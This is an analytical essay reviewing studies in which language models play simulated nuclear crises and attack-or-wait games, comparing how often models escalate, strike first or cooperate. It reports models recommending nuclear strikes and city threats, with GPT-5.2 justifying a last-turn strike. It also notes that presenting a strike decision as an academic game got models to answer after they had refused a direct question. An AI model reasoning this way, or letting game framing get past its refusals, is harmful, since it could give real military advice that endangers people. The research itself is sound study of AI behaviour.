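Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model, but the average rank of each model's actions includes them.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
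| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, it chose an action ranked at 450 or above in every game. Claude's results got worse mainly because it lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2, after winning all three open-ended ones.

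In one of those games, Claude was close to a knockout victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 hadn't followed through on a recent nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and justified a nuclear strike by writing that "there is no future turn to recover". The opponent also can't retaliate against an attack on the last turn.

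If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins came in deadline games. But the deadline games used different scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. In another, defeat meant the end of the government, and the instructions included the words "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario.

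Two details suggest that the deadline itself mattered. One deadline scenario was only a contest over mineral deposits, yet GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there too. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which the game didn't enforce deadlines, and GPT-5.2 held back in those even when told that survival required striking first. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would test this directly.

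### Copies of the same model

When Claude played against a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear-level actions on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. One copy was nearly four points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened its opponent's cities and won, while its opponent made only a lesser nuclear threat. Two copies of Gemini reached the nuclear level on turn 1 and finished on turn 9. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

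Payne suggests that Claude's game escalated quickly because each copy rated the other as credible. He calls this a credibility trap, in which each side believes the other's threats and escalates instead of backing down. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and their game stayed calm, so credibility alone can't explain the difference. It may depend on what each side expects the other to do.

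Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed. Three games that shared a scenario about the loyalty of allies allow a fairer comparison. The game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. The one between Claude and GPT-5.2 escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base and ended after 19 turns. The third game, between two copies of GPT-5.2, was the calm one described above.

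As with the mismatched river guns, the outcome of these games depended on the pairing, but GPT-5.2's weak replies didn't calm the crisis when it faced Claude. On turn 13, Claude chose a limited nuclear strike while GPT-5.2 was still only signalling. Claude reasoned that this was the moment to break its opponent's resolve. Weak replies don't necessarily end a cycle if the other side treats restraint as an opportunity.

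### What the game rewarded

The rules help explain the absence of concessions. The side with the higher-ranked action gained territory, and territory decided who won. A model that made a concession would lose territory unless its opponent conceded even more. All-out nuclear war ended the game without a winner only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a country could destroy its enemy's cities and win. Even a player that disliked war would have had little reason to concede if it understood these incentives.

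The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the scenario about allies, they included a warning that backing down would make other countries defect. Each leader also received a description of its rival, and in one of these the rival's tolerance for risk was "dangerously high". Payne replies that all the models played both sides and kept the same style on each. This is good evidence that the models themselves differ, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would have been with milder instructions.

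Models can also respond differently to the same decision when researchers present it as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models in the study took part. Such experiments may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a real strike, although someone seeking military advice could also present the decision as a game.

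With only 21 games, one unusual game can shift a result by several percentage points. AI companies have also released newer models since the tournament, as Payne expected. His findings are most useful as evidence of what can happen between models, because estimating how often it happens would require many more games.

### A game that ends with the first attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a much simpler game 320 times. In each period, two agents running on the same model chose whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection, so the worst outcome for an agent was to do nothing and be attacked. The game ended after the first attack or after ten peaceful periods.

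In the basic version, the agents didn't know how many periods there would be. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, revealing the number of periods or letting the agents send public messages. He ran each version 20 times with each of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

| Version | Games with an attack | Attacks in the first period | Attacks by two or more agents at once |
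|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 27 |
| **Three agents** | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 51 |
| **Known end** | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 52 |
| **Messages** | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 7 |

The first attack ended the game, so nobody could retaliate. The experiment can show preemption, and GPT-5 often reasoned that attacking would protect it from the worst outcome. But an agent could also attack to get the best outcome, and its choice alone isn't enough to identify its motive.

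Adding a third agent makes an attack more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. But each agent also became more likely to attack. In the basic version, 79 of 160 agents attacked (49 per cent), compared with 149 of 240 (62 per cent) when each game had three agents.

In games with a known end after ten periods, some agents reasoned backwards from the last period and concluded that they should attack immediately. Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic version, was involved in an attack in every one of these games.

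Chupilkin argues that messages reduced conflict by letting the agents signal their intentions and reciprocate. But by his description of the rules, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods. The version with messages had 18 fewer games with an attack than the basic version, and the whole difference arose in the first period, before any agent could have read a message. Writing a message can't have been the cause by itself, because agents in the other versions also wrote messages, which nobody else saw. Knowing that the other agent would later read their messages may have been enough to make the agents more cooperative.

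The agents were also much more peaceful after a first period without an attack. In the basic version and the version with messages, 76 games began this way, and only two of them ended in an attack later.

### Experiments that found restraint

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where an opponent can retaliate. According to Payne's later summary, they recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly. Payne saw similar styles in his nuclear games, although those used newer models.

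This fits GPT-5.2's restraint in his open-ended games, but the deadline games show that a cooperative record in one setting doesn't guarantee restraint in another. Language models that set prices were similarly sensitive to their instructions.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 dilemmas about risks from AI. Each dilemma required only one choice, so this experiment can't show retaliation either. On average, the models chose the action with the best combined outcome for both sides 61 per cent of the time. In dilemmas with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. In one of these dilemmas, a defence minister had to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly. Claude chose to limit them and Grok chose to deploy them.

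GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which also played in Payne's tournament, each achieved the best combined result 91 per cent of the time in dilemmas that resembled the game of chicken. In many of these dilemmas, the combined result was just as good if only one side backed down. The same two models were responsible for all three all-out nuclear attacks in Payne's games. They may have behaved differently because a dilemma with a single choice makes clear how bad it is if neither side backs down, whereas Payne's game gave them territory on every turn in which they escalated further than the other side.

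In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, play out the dispute over Greenland. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. With neutral instructions in English, they cooperated 87 per cent of the time and escalated 10.7 per cent of the time. Escalation rose to 28.6 per cent when the instructions presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and was 10.9 per cent when they stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

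All eight models escalated more under the threatening instructions, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.7 changed least and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, changed most. Escalation also tended to increase after a first round that included a military threat, while games that began with offers tended to stay cooperative. This suggests reciprocity and could be a reaction cycle, but instructions that made a model threaten in the first round might also have made it threaten in the fourth.

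The researchers' check labelled 1,160 of the 3,615 games as mock output, which came from a test program rather than a language model. Most of these were in Danish or Chinese, and the researchers based their main conclusions on the English games. But 317 of the 2,572 English games were also mock output, and the check couldn't classify another 70. If these games were spread evenly across the instructions and were all fully cooperative, the cooperation rate in the remaining games would still be about 85 per cent, so the finding of restraint would hold.

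A more serious limitation is that the models had few ways to do harm. They could at most make military threats or build up forces, and could not attack. A model that chose diplomacy in this game might still escalate in Payne's.

### Comparisons with people

Studies comparing models with people have produced different results. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than experts in a military crisis, but Adl and Williams cite a 2025 finding by Fontana and colleagues that models often cooperate more than people do in adversarial settings. Both findings could be right, because Fontana and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma, where the choices are few and abstract, while a military crisis gives a model a role to play and many forceful actions to choose from.

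Older evidence suggests that automation itself may affect how a simulated crisis ends. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, who found that wargames relying heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. One explanation was that the computer models took too little account of costs that are hard to quantify, such as the moral weight of using nuclear weapons. Those programs worked very differently from language models, whose training data includes a great deal of writing about such costs.

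People may also be better at allowing for accidents. The Harvard volunteers usually kept cooperating after a partner's first defection when they knew that errors occurred and cooperation paid well. But they played for small sums, and most of their partners had no reason to pretend a deliberate defection was an error.

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Experienced officers might have refused to use nuclear weapons at all, or they might have noticed that the higher-ranked action won territory and played to win.
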